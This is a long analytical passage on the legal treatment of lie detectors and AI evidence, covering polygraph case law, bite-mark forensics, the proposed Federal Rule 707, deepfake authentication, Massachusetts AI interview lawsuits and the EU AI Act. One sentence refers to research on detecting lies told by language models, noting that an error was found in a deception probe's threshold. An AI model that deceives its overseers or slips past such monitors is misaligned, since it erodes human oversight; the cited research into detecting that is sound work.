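Rule-makers received more than 500 comments on the proposed changes, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, reads the committee's explanatory note as criticism of courts that resisted the stricter approach of a 2000 amendment. Some judges had left doubts about an expert's method to the jury. Under the new wording, the judge has to resolve those doubts first, and should exclude an expert whose method is as likely to be unreliable as reliable.

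The fourth condition changed too. It used to require that the expert had applied the methods reliably, and now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of them. This makes it easier for a judge to stop an expert from using a sound method to support an exaggerated conclusion. If a court ever accepted the polygraph, an examiner might be allowed to say that a suspect reacted more strongly to the question about the theft, but not that he was certainly lying.

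### United States v. Scheffer

The Supreme Court considered the polygraph itself in 1998. Edward Scheffer, an airman in California, had volunteered as an informant in Air Force drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the result came back, took a polygraph test. He denied using drugs since joining the Air Force. The examiner saw no sign of deception, but the urine contained methamphetamine.

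Scheffer told his court-martial that he must have taken the drug without knowing it, and he wanted to use the polygraph he had passed as evidence. Military Rule of Evidence 707 (which is separate from the draft federal Rule 707 on AI evidence) bans all polygraph evidence from military trials. He argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), eight of the nine justices upheld a ban on polygraph evidence. Justice Thomas wrote that "there is simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable" and cited estimates of its accuracy ranging from 87 percent to little better than a coin toss. He concluded that, given this disagreement, rule-makers could reasonably exclude the evidence altogether.

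Thomas gave two further reasons, which only three other justices joined. He thought that a polygraph examiner intrudes on the jury's task of judging who is telling the truth, and that jurors might give too much weight to an expert who seems infallible. He also worried that polygraph evidence would distract every trial that used it with arguments over the questions, the examiner's skill and whether the defendant had cheated on the test.

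Justice Kennedy and three colleagues accepted the ban but doubted that it was wise. They and Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, rejected the argument about juries, so a majority of the Court did not believe jurors need protecting from a polygraph result. Stevens thought such a ban was especially unsuited to the military because it trains its examiners carefully and relies on the test in many of its own decisions. He pointed out that a court-martial would have to exclude the polygraph even if it were more reliable than the urine test.

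Kennedy also pointed out that it was inconsistent for the government to use the polygraph heavily in security decisions while arguing in court that the test was inaccurate. Thomas replied that the government uses it mainly for screening and investigations, where the consequences are less severe than in a criminal trial. That is a fair answer when a failed test only leads investigators to look further, but it is much less convincing when an employee loses a job or a clearance.

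The best-known evidence about jurors comes from *People v. Kenny*, a 1938 hold-up trial in New York. The judge admitted a lie test by Walter Summers, a Jesuit priest and psychologist, and a lawyer later questioned the jury. Six jurors considered the testimony conclusive proof and five accepted it "without question", according to a 2019 article by the legal scholar Marion Oswald. But Summers had told them that his device was 100 percent accurate. The jurors may have been responding more to that claim than to the lie test itself, and a judge can forbid an expert to make such a claim without excluding the test.

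### Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada relied much more heavily on the role of the jury in *R. v. Béland* (1987). Two men charged with conspiring to commit a robbery denied it on the witness stand and offered to take polygraph tests. The majority held that polygraph results were inadmissible. Canadian law already barred parties from calling witnesses merely to say that another witness is truthful, and from supporting testimony with the witness's own earlier statements. It also allowed expert opinion only on matters beyond ordinary experience, and the majority thought jurors could judge truthfulness without an expert.

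The majority said that even a significant error rate would not have been enough on its own to exclude the polygraph, since courts routinely deal with human error. This implies that a much better polygraph would face the same objections. The decision gives clearer guidance than *Frye*, but it also means researchers could not win over Canadian courts simply by improving their evidence. The exclusion does not prove that the test doesn't work.

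### New Mexico's rule

*Scheffer* permits a ban on polygraph evidence but does not require one, and American states differ. In 2003, a New Mexico trial judge counted 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, that excluded the evidence entirely and 17 that admitted it only if both sides had agreed beforehand. Some courts have argued that an agreement makes the test more accurate because the two sides choose a more impartial examiner and the person tested has more to fear. Massachusetts, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Wisconsin admitted polygraph evidence for years and then banned it again. Wisconsin's supreme court restored its ban after seven years because no adequate standards had emerged to guide trial judges.

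New Mexico is the exception. It adopted the liberal draft of the federal evidence rules in 1973, before the federal courts did, according to *Lee V. Martinez (2004)* (2005), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal. Under its Rule 11-707, a judge may admit an examiner's opinion about whether a witness was truthful if the test meets these conditions:

- the examiner has at least five years' experience or equivalent academic training, and 20 hours of continuing education in the past year;
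- the examiner knew the person's background, health and education before the test;
- the test included at least two relevant questions and produced at least three charts;
- the examiner scored the charts numerically, by a method that polygraph experts generally accept;
- a recording exists of the whole test and the interview before it.

In 2003 the state's supreme court asked the trial judge, Richard Knowles, to examine whether the polygraph met the *Daubert* standard. After seven days of hearings he concluded that it did not. The supreme court disagreed and kept the rule.

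Minzner's opinion goes through the *Daubert* factors in turn. Prosecutors had argued that studies showed the polygraph did not work, and Minzner took this as a concession that it could be tested, which satisfied the first factor. By that reasoning, a technique that had failed every test would also satisfy it. She considered the second factor satisfied because researchers were debating the polygraph in peer-reviewed journals, whatever they concluded. She relied on the National Research Council's figures for error rates and left the jury to weigh its warning that the figures were probably too high. She gave little weight to general acceptance, since scientists had neither accepted the polygraph nor uniformly rejected it.

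Knowles and the supreme court also drew opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic. Suppose that 90 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the polygraph correctly classifies 90 percent of the guilty and 90 percent of the innocent. Nine guilty and nine innocent defendants will pass, so someone who passes has a 50 percent chance of being truthful, up from 10 percent before the test. Minzner was right that this makes a pass relevant evidence, and Knowles was right that it would mislead jurors to tell them that the test is 90 percent accurate.

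Minzner proposed cross-examination as the remedy, but to explain the low figure, a prosecutor would have to tell the jury that most defendants are guilty, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Knowles suggested, more practically, that if the polygraph ever became reliable enough to admit, judges should stop examiners from giving any percentage when they first testify.

Minzner also appealed to fairness. Officials who oppose a defendant's polygraph evidence in court often rely on the polygraph themselves when they decide whom to arrest or prosecute. This is a good argument for treating both sides alike, but a court could do that just as well by restricting officials' use of the polygraph.

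The rule is used in practice. In a trial described by the New Mexico Court of Appeals (2021), both sides questioned prospective jurors about their views on the polygraph, and the defence told the jury it would have to assess the test's reliability.

### Why courts admitted bite marks

While most American courts were excluding the polygraph, they admitted other forensic methods with much less evidence behind them. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld a conviction that relied on dentists who had matched the defendant's teeth to a bite on the victim's nose. The court conceded that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks, but reasoned that the judge could check the match himself by looking at the models and photographs. Other courts followed the decision.

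Arizona courts had refused polygraph results since 1962 unless both sides agreed to them, but in 1992 an Arizona jury heard an expert match Ray Krone's teeth to a bite on a murdered woman. The jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to death. DNA later pointed to another man, and Krone went free in 2002. In a 2009 review of forensic science, the National Research Council found that no method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link a trace to one particular person. Leonetti, in *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus*, writes that criminal law has been quick to adopt poorly validated forensic techniques and has convicted innocent people as a result.

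Courts therefore excluded the polygraph, which had dozens of accuracy studies, and admitted bite-mark comparison, which had almost none. Part of the reason is the distinction Thomas drew in *Scheffer*, where he said that experts on fingerprints, bullets or DNA tell jurors about things outside their knowledge, while a polygraph examiner offers only another opinion on a witness's honesty. But this distinction is a reason to check the dentist's method more carefully, because jurors have some experience of liars and none of bite marks, and so are less able to notice when a dentist is wrong.

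The field a court consulted also mattered. For lie detection, the *Frye* court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had no stake in the answer. Courts deciding whether bite mark comparison was generally accepted usually heard from forensic dentists who practised it. Bite mark comparison had no independent university discipline like psychology, whose researchers were ready to testify against the polygraph.

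Polygraph and bite-mark evidence also tend to come from opposite sides. Knowles noted that most disputes over polygraph evidence begin with a defendant who has passed a test arranged by his own lawyer, whereas bite-mark evidence usually comes from prosecutors. Judges may trust the prosecution's experts more, but that cannot fully explain the polygraph bans, because they also stop prosecutors from using a test that the defendant failed.

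Judges also confused whether fingerprints are unique with whether examiners match them correctly. At Frye's trial, his lawyer pointed out that courts had resisted fingerprints too. Judge McCoy replied that courts had accepted them once enough photographs showed that no two people's prints were alike. But an examiner may match a smudged print to the wrong person even if every finger is unique. McCoy would not admit a lie test unless the instrument was infallible, yet he did not ask how often fingerprint examiners were wrong. Once higher courts had approved a forensic method, later judges could cite the approval instead of asking about its error rate.

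The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was partly a response to this record. Daniel Capra, a law professor who worked on it, writes in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a 2016 report by the president's science advisers convinced him that forensic testimony was in a sad state. But rule-makers decided against a separate rule for forensic experts. According to committee material in Open Casebook, they feared that it would overlap with Rule 702 and that writing detailed standards would require extensive help from scientists. Judges still have to apply the general rule to each method, including methods that courts have approved for decades.

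### Uses that no court supervises

A court's refusal to admit a test affects only what the jury hears. Police can still give a suspect a polygraph test, tell him he failed, and use any confession that follows. In *R. v. Oickle* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a confession to a series of fires that police had obtained this way. The confession was the most damaging evidence at trial, where the polygraph result itself was not used.

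In New Mexico, the defence may also have no polygraph chart to show an expert, despite the state's detailed rule. Yohalem (2025), in *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens*, considered a police polygraph test in a child abuse investigation. A trial judge had penalised the prosecution for failing to produce the test's recording and data. The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that if prosecutors do not offer the polygraph result itself, they can use the interrogation that followed without handing them over. The examiner's reading of the chart may still have shaped that interrogation.

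Oswald argues that the polygraph's main lesson for machine learning is that American courts mostly rejected lie detectors, yet their use to vet employees, investigate fraud and assess evidence kept growing outside the courts. Congress did not bar most private employers from using the tests until 1988, fifty years after the *Kenny* trial. Oswald expects machine learning, especially with commercial interests behind it, to "expand to fill whatever gap is available". She points to prediction and emotion-reading tools that companies already sell for hiring, fraud detection and immigration. She proposes setting standards of scientific validity and relevance for each kind of use, and forbidding some uses until a tool meets them.

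The history partly supports her. But the 1988 law shows that a legislature can close such a gap, at least for private employers. Government agencies also kept using the polygraph, so commercial interest was not the only force behind its spread.

Like the polygraph, newer lie detectors have met resistance in court but are promoted for use elsewhere. In 2012 a federal appeals court excluded a brain scan offered to show that a defendant was truthful. Leonetti expects courts to have similar reasons to reject tests based on brain waves, eye movements or pupil responses. Yet Converus, which sells an eye-tracking test, has promoted it for vetting refugees, a decision that officials make without a jury. Software can also score thousands of applicants in the two hours that a polygraph examiner may spend on the preliminary interview alone.

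## How courts are handling evidence produced by AI

In American federal courts, the test for admitting an AI system's output depends on which witness presents it. If an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the method is reliable. Rule 702 may not apply to a police officer who puts a photograph into a face recognition program and repeats the name it returned, because he is not giving an expert opinion of his own.

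Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, illustrates this gap with a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. Rule 902(13) even lets a party submit a computer's output without a witness, using a written certificate to show that the output is genuine, but the certificate doesn't show that the output is correct.

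The hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what others said out of court, does not keep out AI output either, because it covers only what people say. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reprints a summary of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule clearly stops an officer or a victim from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

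If a witness presents an AI program's output without testifying as an expert, a judge can still exclude the testimony as misleading but doesn't have to ask how often the program is wrong. Polygraph evidence never had this advantage, because an examiner had to interpret the chart and the other side could challenge him as an expert.

### Three rulings on software

Judges have examined software closely when someone challenged it. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man accused of a fatal shooting outside a bar near Seattle wanted to show the jury a mobile phone video that his expert had sharpened with AI. The program made the picture clearer by adding detail that the camera had not recorded. The trial judge applied Washington State's version of the *Frye* test and excluded the sharpened video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, though the jury could still see the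 original.

Like the *Frye* court in 1923, the judge had to choose which field to consult. Film editors use such programs routinely, and he might well have found general acceptance among them. But editors want a picture that looks good, while a forensic analyst wants to know whether the gun in the picture was actually there.

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a sample from several people. Michigan police had found a pistol with DNA from three people on it, and STRmix linked only about 7 percent of that DNA to Gissantaner. The program calculated that the sample was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision.

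The appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors and relied heavily on published tests. In one, researchers ran the program on 300,000 people whose DNA they knew was not in the mixture, and it correctly excluded 99.1 percent of them, a false positive rate of 0.9 percent. Researchers can be sure of the right answers in tests like this because a laboratory can mix the samples itself. Polygraph researchers have that certainty only in mock crimes. The court did not insist on fully independent testing, and it accepted studies that the program's developers had helped to write.

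In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court considered a face recognition search that the jury would not hear about. New Jersey police had sent an image of a robber to the New York police, whose search suggested Francisco Arteaga. Witnesses then picked him out from a set of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the face recognition program, including its error rates, and about how the analyst had run the search.

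The order required disclosure but not proof that the program worked. The disclosure was still valuable, because a face recognition program finds people who look like the robber, and a witness who sees such a person among strangers may easily pick him. The witness's choice then appears to confirm the program's result, although both may reflect the same resemblance.

None of these rulings settles what happens when a witness with no expertise presents the output at trial. Experts presented the video and the DNA result, and the New Jersey prosecutors did not plan to use the face match as evidence.

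### The first draft of Rule 707

The federal committee tried to close the gap with a proposed Rule 707, which it released for comment in August 2025. The military rule that bans polygraph evidence and the New Mexico rule that admits it are also numbered 707, but this is a coincidence, and neither concerns AI.

Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee chose a separate rule partly because the judiciary had amended Rule 702 as recently as 2023.

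The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda book. The legal news site Above the Law noted that lawyers who bring class actions and lawyers who work for companies both objected, which is unusual.

The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules for experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. Other critics told the committee that there was no problem yet and that it should wait to see how AI develops.

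The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

The Bar Association is right that Rule 702 covers an expert who uses AI, but the proposed rule was meant for cases without an expert. It is hard to tell how common those cases are. There are few published decisions, but that is weak evidence that the cases are rare, because a judge usually has no reason to write an opinion when admitting a printout that nobody challenges.

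The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, applauded the draft rule's aims but said its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but lawyers might introduce AI evidence without an expert more often if a rule described how to do it.

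The American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, called the rule overly broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad as well. Taken alone, it could cover a cash register receipt. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude the output of machines that only record something.

Some commentators wanted a standard written for machines. Judges should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms", according to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for the first hearing. The drawback is that the same program would then face different requirements depending on whether an expert presented its output.

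### The May 2026 redraft

The committee rewrote the rule in response.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony from a human | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| What the party offering it must show | The four conditions of Rule 702 | The same four conditions, written out in the rule |
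| Whether an expert is needed | No such requirement | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | No such requirement | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond |

The definition of AI comes from a 2020 act of Congress. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it could include some fairly simple software.

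The committee's draft note matters more than the definition, because it lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case;
- whether anybody has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether somebody else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing side can get access to it;
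- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why the process works.

If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But the party offering it can overcome that problem with an expert who explains how developers trained the system and validation studies that show a low error rate. The National Research Council committee took a similar position on the polygraph, that good enough results could justify some uses of a test without a strong theory.

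Under the draft note, the judge should also consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong, because a lawyer can cross-examine a human expert but not a program. Cross-examination can be effective even when the expert has used AI. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

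On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to release the redraft for another round of comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the text in the autumn and help decide whether any rule was needed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the delay meant no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years.

### Deepfakes and the October 2026 meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. It began with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on labelling AI content at its source, so they have a professional interest in this alternative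 to detection, but they also know the technology well.

Courts now admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who was there usually suffices. A working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would raise that standard in disputed cases. A party who alleges a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item with AI. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

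Evidence for the challenge could include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, or other facts that contradict the recording. It could also include a score from detection software. That score would be AI output too, and a judge would have to ask how often the software flags genuine recordings, including ones that a phone has compressed or a lawyer has copied several times.

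In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, 15 of the 931 judges who replied said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. That count leaves out any fakes that nobody suspected. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

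The committee has not approved Rule 901(c), and federal courts still have no rule written for AI output. Bellin writes that the August 2025 draft of Rule 707 did not advance beyond its public comment period.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. A police officer could then no longer testify that ChatGPT had named the defendant, for the same reason that he generally cannot testify that a neighbour had.

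Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit for AI evidence because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. But the rule has many exceptions for statements that courts consider trustworthy enough without cross-examination, and Bellin calls this framework "surprisingly well-suited" to deciding which AI evidence to admit. If AI output were treated as hearsay, experts could presumably still rely on it, since the present rules let them rely on hearsay that other experts in their field would reasonably use.

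If the hearsay rule applied to a program's statements, a judge would exclude them unless the lawyer offering them found an exception, so the defendant would no longer have to discover what was wrong with the program. The weak point is the exceptions, which lawmakers wrote with people in mind. One covers records that a business makes routinely, on the theory that businesses need accurate records. A company that scores every job applicant's honesty from video also makes records routinely, but it may never learn whether the scores are right. A judge can still exclude an untrustworthy record, but the opposing side has to show that it is untrustworthy, which returns the burden to the party who knows least about the program.

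### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is drafting rules of civil procedure that cover both AI output and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that the draft text was due that month. The rules would not apply to criminal trials, where American civil liberties lawyers see the most urgent problem. Their value for AI output will depend on whether a party must prove that a system is accurate or only disclose that it used one. Disclosure alone would help an opponent who can afford an expert.

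Canadian judges have non-binding guidance for criminal cases. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the council applies existing principles and warns that a party may pass off a fake as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The council cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body camera footage was a deepfake. The first step of the American draft on deepfakes would have led to the same result.

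### Which old mistakes the proposals would catch

Suppose a police officer runs the video of a suspect's interview through lie detection software and wants to tell a jury that the suspect lied. Suppose the software's developer also made some of the same mistakes as polygraph researchers and the makers of face-reading programs. Bellin's proposal would exclude the result by default, whatever the mistake was. Under the redrafted Rule 707, the judge would have to find the mistake to exclude the result, and some mistakes are much easier to find than others.

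The easiest flaw for a judge to notice would be a test on the wrong people. If the developer had tried the software only on volunteers playing travellers, as iBorderCtrl's developers did, the judge should notice that their circumstances were unlike a police interview. Asking about the training data would similarly reveal that a developer had tested a detector of AI-written text only on native speakers of English.

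A confound is harder to see. If all the truthful videos came from one source and all the deceptive ones from another, the developer could report a very low error rate in good faith. An independent evaluator with access to the videos would have a fair chance of finding the problem, as Bowyer and colleagues did with the mugshots. The redraft's questions about independent testing and access are therefore among its best features, and they would also have helped with bite marks.

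The redraft does much less to address ground truth. A judge who wanted validation in similar circumstances would prefer a study of real police interviews to a laboratory study, but studies of real interviews often rely on confessions for the right answers, which can make a worthless test look accurate. The draft note's list of questions omits how researchers knew the right answers, although the list is not meant to be complete and a good opposing expert would raise the issue.

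Neither proposal addresses the base rate. Suppose police search 10 million photographs with a program that wrongly matches one photograph in a million. About ten innocent people will match. Even if the program also finds the culprit, a person identified only by the search has about one chance in 11 of being the culprit. An expert could truthfully tell the jury that the error rate is one in a million, and a general warning that machines make mistakes would not help jurors see how little that figure proves. The judge or the opposing expert would have to tell them how many photographs the police searched.

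The proposals also cover only evidence that a party offers at trial. Under the redraft, prosecutors would have to give notice of AI evidence they planned to use in court, but not of a face match that only led police to a suspect. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so a defendant may be convicted before any judge has examined how the software identified him.

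## Professional bodies, regulators and legislatures as gatekeepers

Judges examine a detection claim only when somebody offers a tool's result in court. Most people encounter these tools elsewhere, when they apply for a job, cross a border or hand in an essay. In those settings, professional bodies, regulators and legislatures decide what a seller has to show, and they differ in what they can demand and whom they have to satisfy.

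| Gatekeeper | What it can demand | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' association | Training and approved methods, from its own members | Practitioners who pay its dues |
| Scientific or medical association | Nothing from outsiders, though it can publish an opinion | Scientists or doctors, most of whom do not sell the test |
| Journal | Methods, data and corrections, from authors who want to publish | Its publisher, reviewers and readers |
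| Legislature | Almost anything, including a ban | Voters, and the interests that lobby it |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows | The government that appoints its heads, and the courts |

### The phrenological societies

The Edinburgh society that Combe founded in 1820 collected skulls and casts and heard papers, and from 1823 the phrenologists had their own journal. Phrenologists in other British towns set up similar societies. Members criticised each other, as Combe and Spurzheim did over organ number 3. But most people joined because they already believed in phrenology, and a member who decided that there were no organs had little reason to stay.

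People outside the phrenological societies controlled university posts and the main scientific meetings. The philosopher Sir William Hamilton read papers against phrenology to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in the 1820s, and in 1836 the town council chose him over the phrenologist George Combe for the university's chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science gave phrenology no section at its meetings. In 1838 phrenologists formed their own association, which met in Newcastle, where the British Association also met that year.

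Phrenologists replied that Galileo and William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, had also been ridiculed. Defenders of any rejected theory can make the same comparison. But phrenologists were right that the brain has specialised regions, which some of their critics had denied.

The exclusion worked within science, but it didn't affect the Fowler brothers, who needed no university post to charge for a reading.

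### Examiners, doctors and psychologists on the polygraph

Polygraph examiners have a more demanding association than the phrenologists had. The American Polygraph Association, founded in 1966, accredits training schools and sets standards of practice. Since 2012 it has required published studies to support each technique. For tests intended as court evidence, the studies must show an average accuracy of at least 90 percent, with no more than 20 percent of results inconclusive. For investigative tests, 80 percent accuracy is enough.

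These accuracy figures leave out inconclusive results. A technique that only just met the standard for court evidence would give the right answer for 72 percent of the people tested, the wrong answer for 8 percent and no answer for 20 percent. A survey that the association published in 2011 put the average accuracy of its validated techniques at about 87 percent, with about 13 percent of results inconclusive, which means about 76 percent of people would get a right answer. The 87 percent average is slightly below the "more than 90 percent" that the association gives for a properly performed test. The survey relied on the kinds of laboratory and field studies that critics of the polygraph dispute.

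The American Medical Association's scientific council reviewed the polygraph in 1986. It found that the test could identify guilty people with 75 to 97 percent accuracy, but often flagged too many innocent people to be the sole basis for deciding guilt. The council accepted that police might use the result alongside other information. It said nobody had adequately validated the polygraph for screening staff.

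In 2004 the American Psychological Association said that, in the view of most psychologists, the evidence for the polygraph's accuracy as a lie detector is thin. This was harsher than the National Research Council's finding a year earlier that tests about one known event do much better than chance. A reader who saw only the association's statement would probably be surprised by the council's figures.

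The doctors and the examiners disagree more about what the accuracy figures justify than about the figures themselves. The doctors' accuracy range for guilty people includes the examiners' average. The examiners' association depends on people who earn their living from the test, and it has approved techniques for screening, where both the doctors and the National Research Council found the evidence poor. The doctors and psychologists have much less at stake, but their associations have no power over examiners, who do not need to belong to either one.

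The National Research Council committee suggested addressing this conflict of interest by having the government fund more research on detecting deception, run by organisations that neither use the techniques nor train people in them. At the time, the main federal centre for polygraph research was the Department of Defense's polygraph institute, which also trained the government's examiners. The committee could only advise, and the institute's successor, the National Center for Credibility Assessment, still does both the research and the training.

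Research on lie detection in language models shows why the advice matters. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell lie detectors, found the error in the Apollo probe's threshold by reading the published code. The result had looked so good that the probe's developers had no reason to doubt it.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

In 1988 the US Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. It also bars them from using test results or punishing anyone who refuses a test. The Department of Labor enforces the law, and workers can sue.

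The Act has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal security agencies may also test some contractors' staff.
- Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may give the polygraph to applicants for certain jobs.
- An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take the polygraph if the employee had access to the property and there is reasonable suspicion.

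The exemption for theft fits the scientific evidence fairly well, because it covers one known event and the employer cannot dismiss somebody on the result alone. Congress also exempted governments, security firms and drug companies, the employers that most wanted the test, and allowed them to use it for screening, for which the evidence is much weaker.

The Act's restrictions apply whether or not a lie detector works. Workers therefore don't have to find an expert to show that the machine is wrong, but their protection depends heavily on how the Act defines a lie detector. The definition covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. The Department of Labor's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, even when a machine scores them.

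After the polygraph ban, employers turned to honesty questionnaires, which were also supposed to identify dishonest applicants but were not covered by the law. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found too little research to say whether these questionnaires predicted dishonesty. A task force of the American Psychological Association was more favourable the following year, though it criticised publishers for keeping their research secret.

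Under the Act's definition, AI interview software that measures stress in an applicant's voice and reports on their honesty looks much like the devices the Act names. Software that scores a transcript of the answers looks more like an exempt questionnaire, even if the seller advertises both as measures of integrity.

### Massachusetts and AI job interviews

Massachusetts has a broader law. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion about honesty, according to *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Job applications must also carry a notice that such tests are unlawful.

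Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and had to record a video interview on the HireVue platform. He did not get the job. According to HR Dive, he later learned that software from another company, Affectiva, had analysed his face. The law firm Proskauer quotes the claim that the platform scored applicants on qualities including "reliability, honesty, and integrity". In his *Second Amended Complaint*, Baker says he would have refused the interview had he known it was a lie detector test.

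In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss Baker's claim that CVS had left out the notice required by law, as New England Biz Law Update (2024) reported. CVS and Baker settled that summer, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. Lawyers have since brought dozens of class actions under the same law, and judges have reached different conclusions.

| Employer | Tool | Outcome |
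|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | HireVue interview | October 2025: judge dismissed the lie detector claim and sent the notice claim to state court |
| AT&T | Job assessment that told applicants to answer honestly | February 2026: judge dismissed the case |
| Amazon | "Workstyle Assessment" | February 2026: judge allowed the case to continue |

In the JPMorgan case, Judge Brian Murphy held that a tool is a lie detector only if the employer uses it as one. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) reprints his example of an employer who gives applicants an IQ test because he believes people with certain scores are deceitful. The employer would probably be breaking the law, even if the belief is silly. HireVue can measure many things, and the applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had not shown that JPMorgan was using it to judge truthfulness. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke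 Mass. Law* reports that an appeals court panel appeared doubtful of Saint Cyr's case in July 2026.

Manganis (2026) reports in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* that the judge in the AT&T case rejected the argument that telling applicants to be honest turns an assessment into a lie detector test. The case against Amazon was stronger because it concerned a stated purpose. The complaint alleges that Amazon uses its tool to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism and fabrications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026).

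Murphy's reading follows the words of the law, but it is hard on applicants, who see the interview questions and perhaps the seller's advertising but not the contracts and emails that show the employer's purpose. A judge can dismiss the case before the applicant has a right to see those. The reading also rewards careful wording. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid suppliers that use phrases such as "honesty scoring" and to ask existing suppliers to change their language, which a supplier could do without changing its software.

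HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, saying that facial analysis added little to predictions based on applicants' words. Buyers should want this kind of evidence about incremental validity, but no law had required the company to look for it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some detection claims and sets conditions for others. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data (data about the body, such as a face or voice). Its preamble raises doubts much like those of Barrett and colleagues about whether emotions can be read this way. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system also infers how the person feels.

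| Use of AI | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring an individual's sexual orientation, political opinions or religion from biometric data | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
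| Recognising emotions in other settings | Operator must tell the people concerned | 2 August 2026 |
| The same | High-risk rules | 2 December 2027 |
| Lie detectors used by police, migration, asylum or border authorities | High-risk rules | 2 December 2027 |

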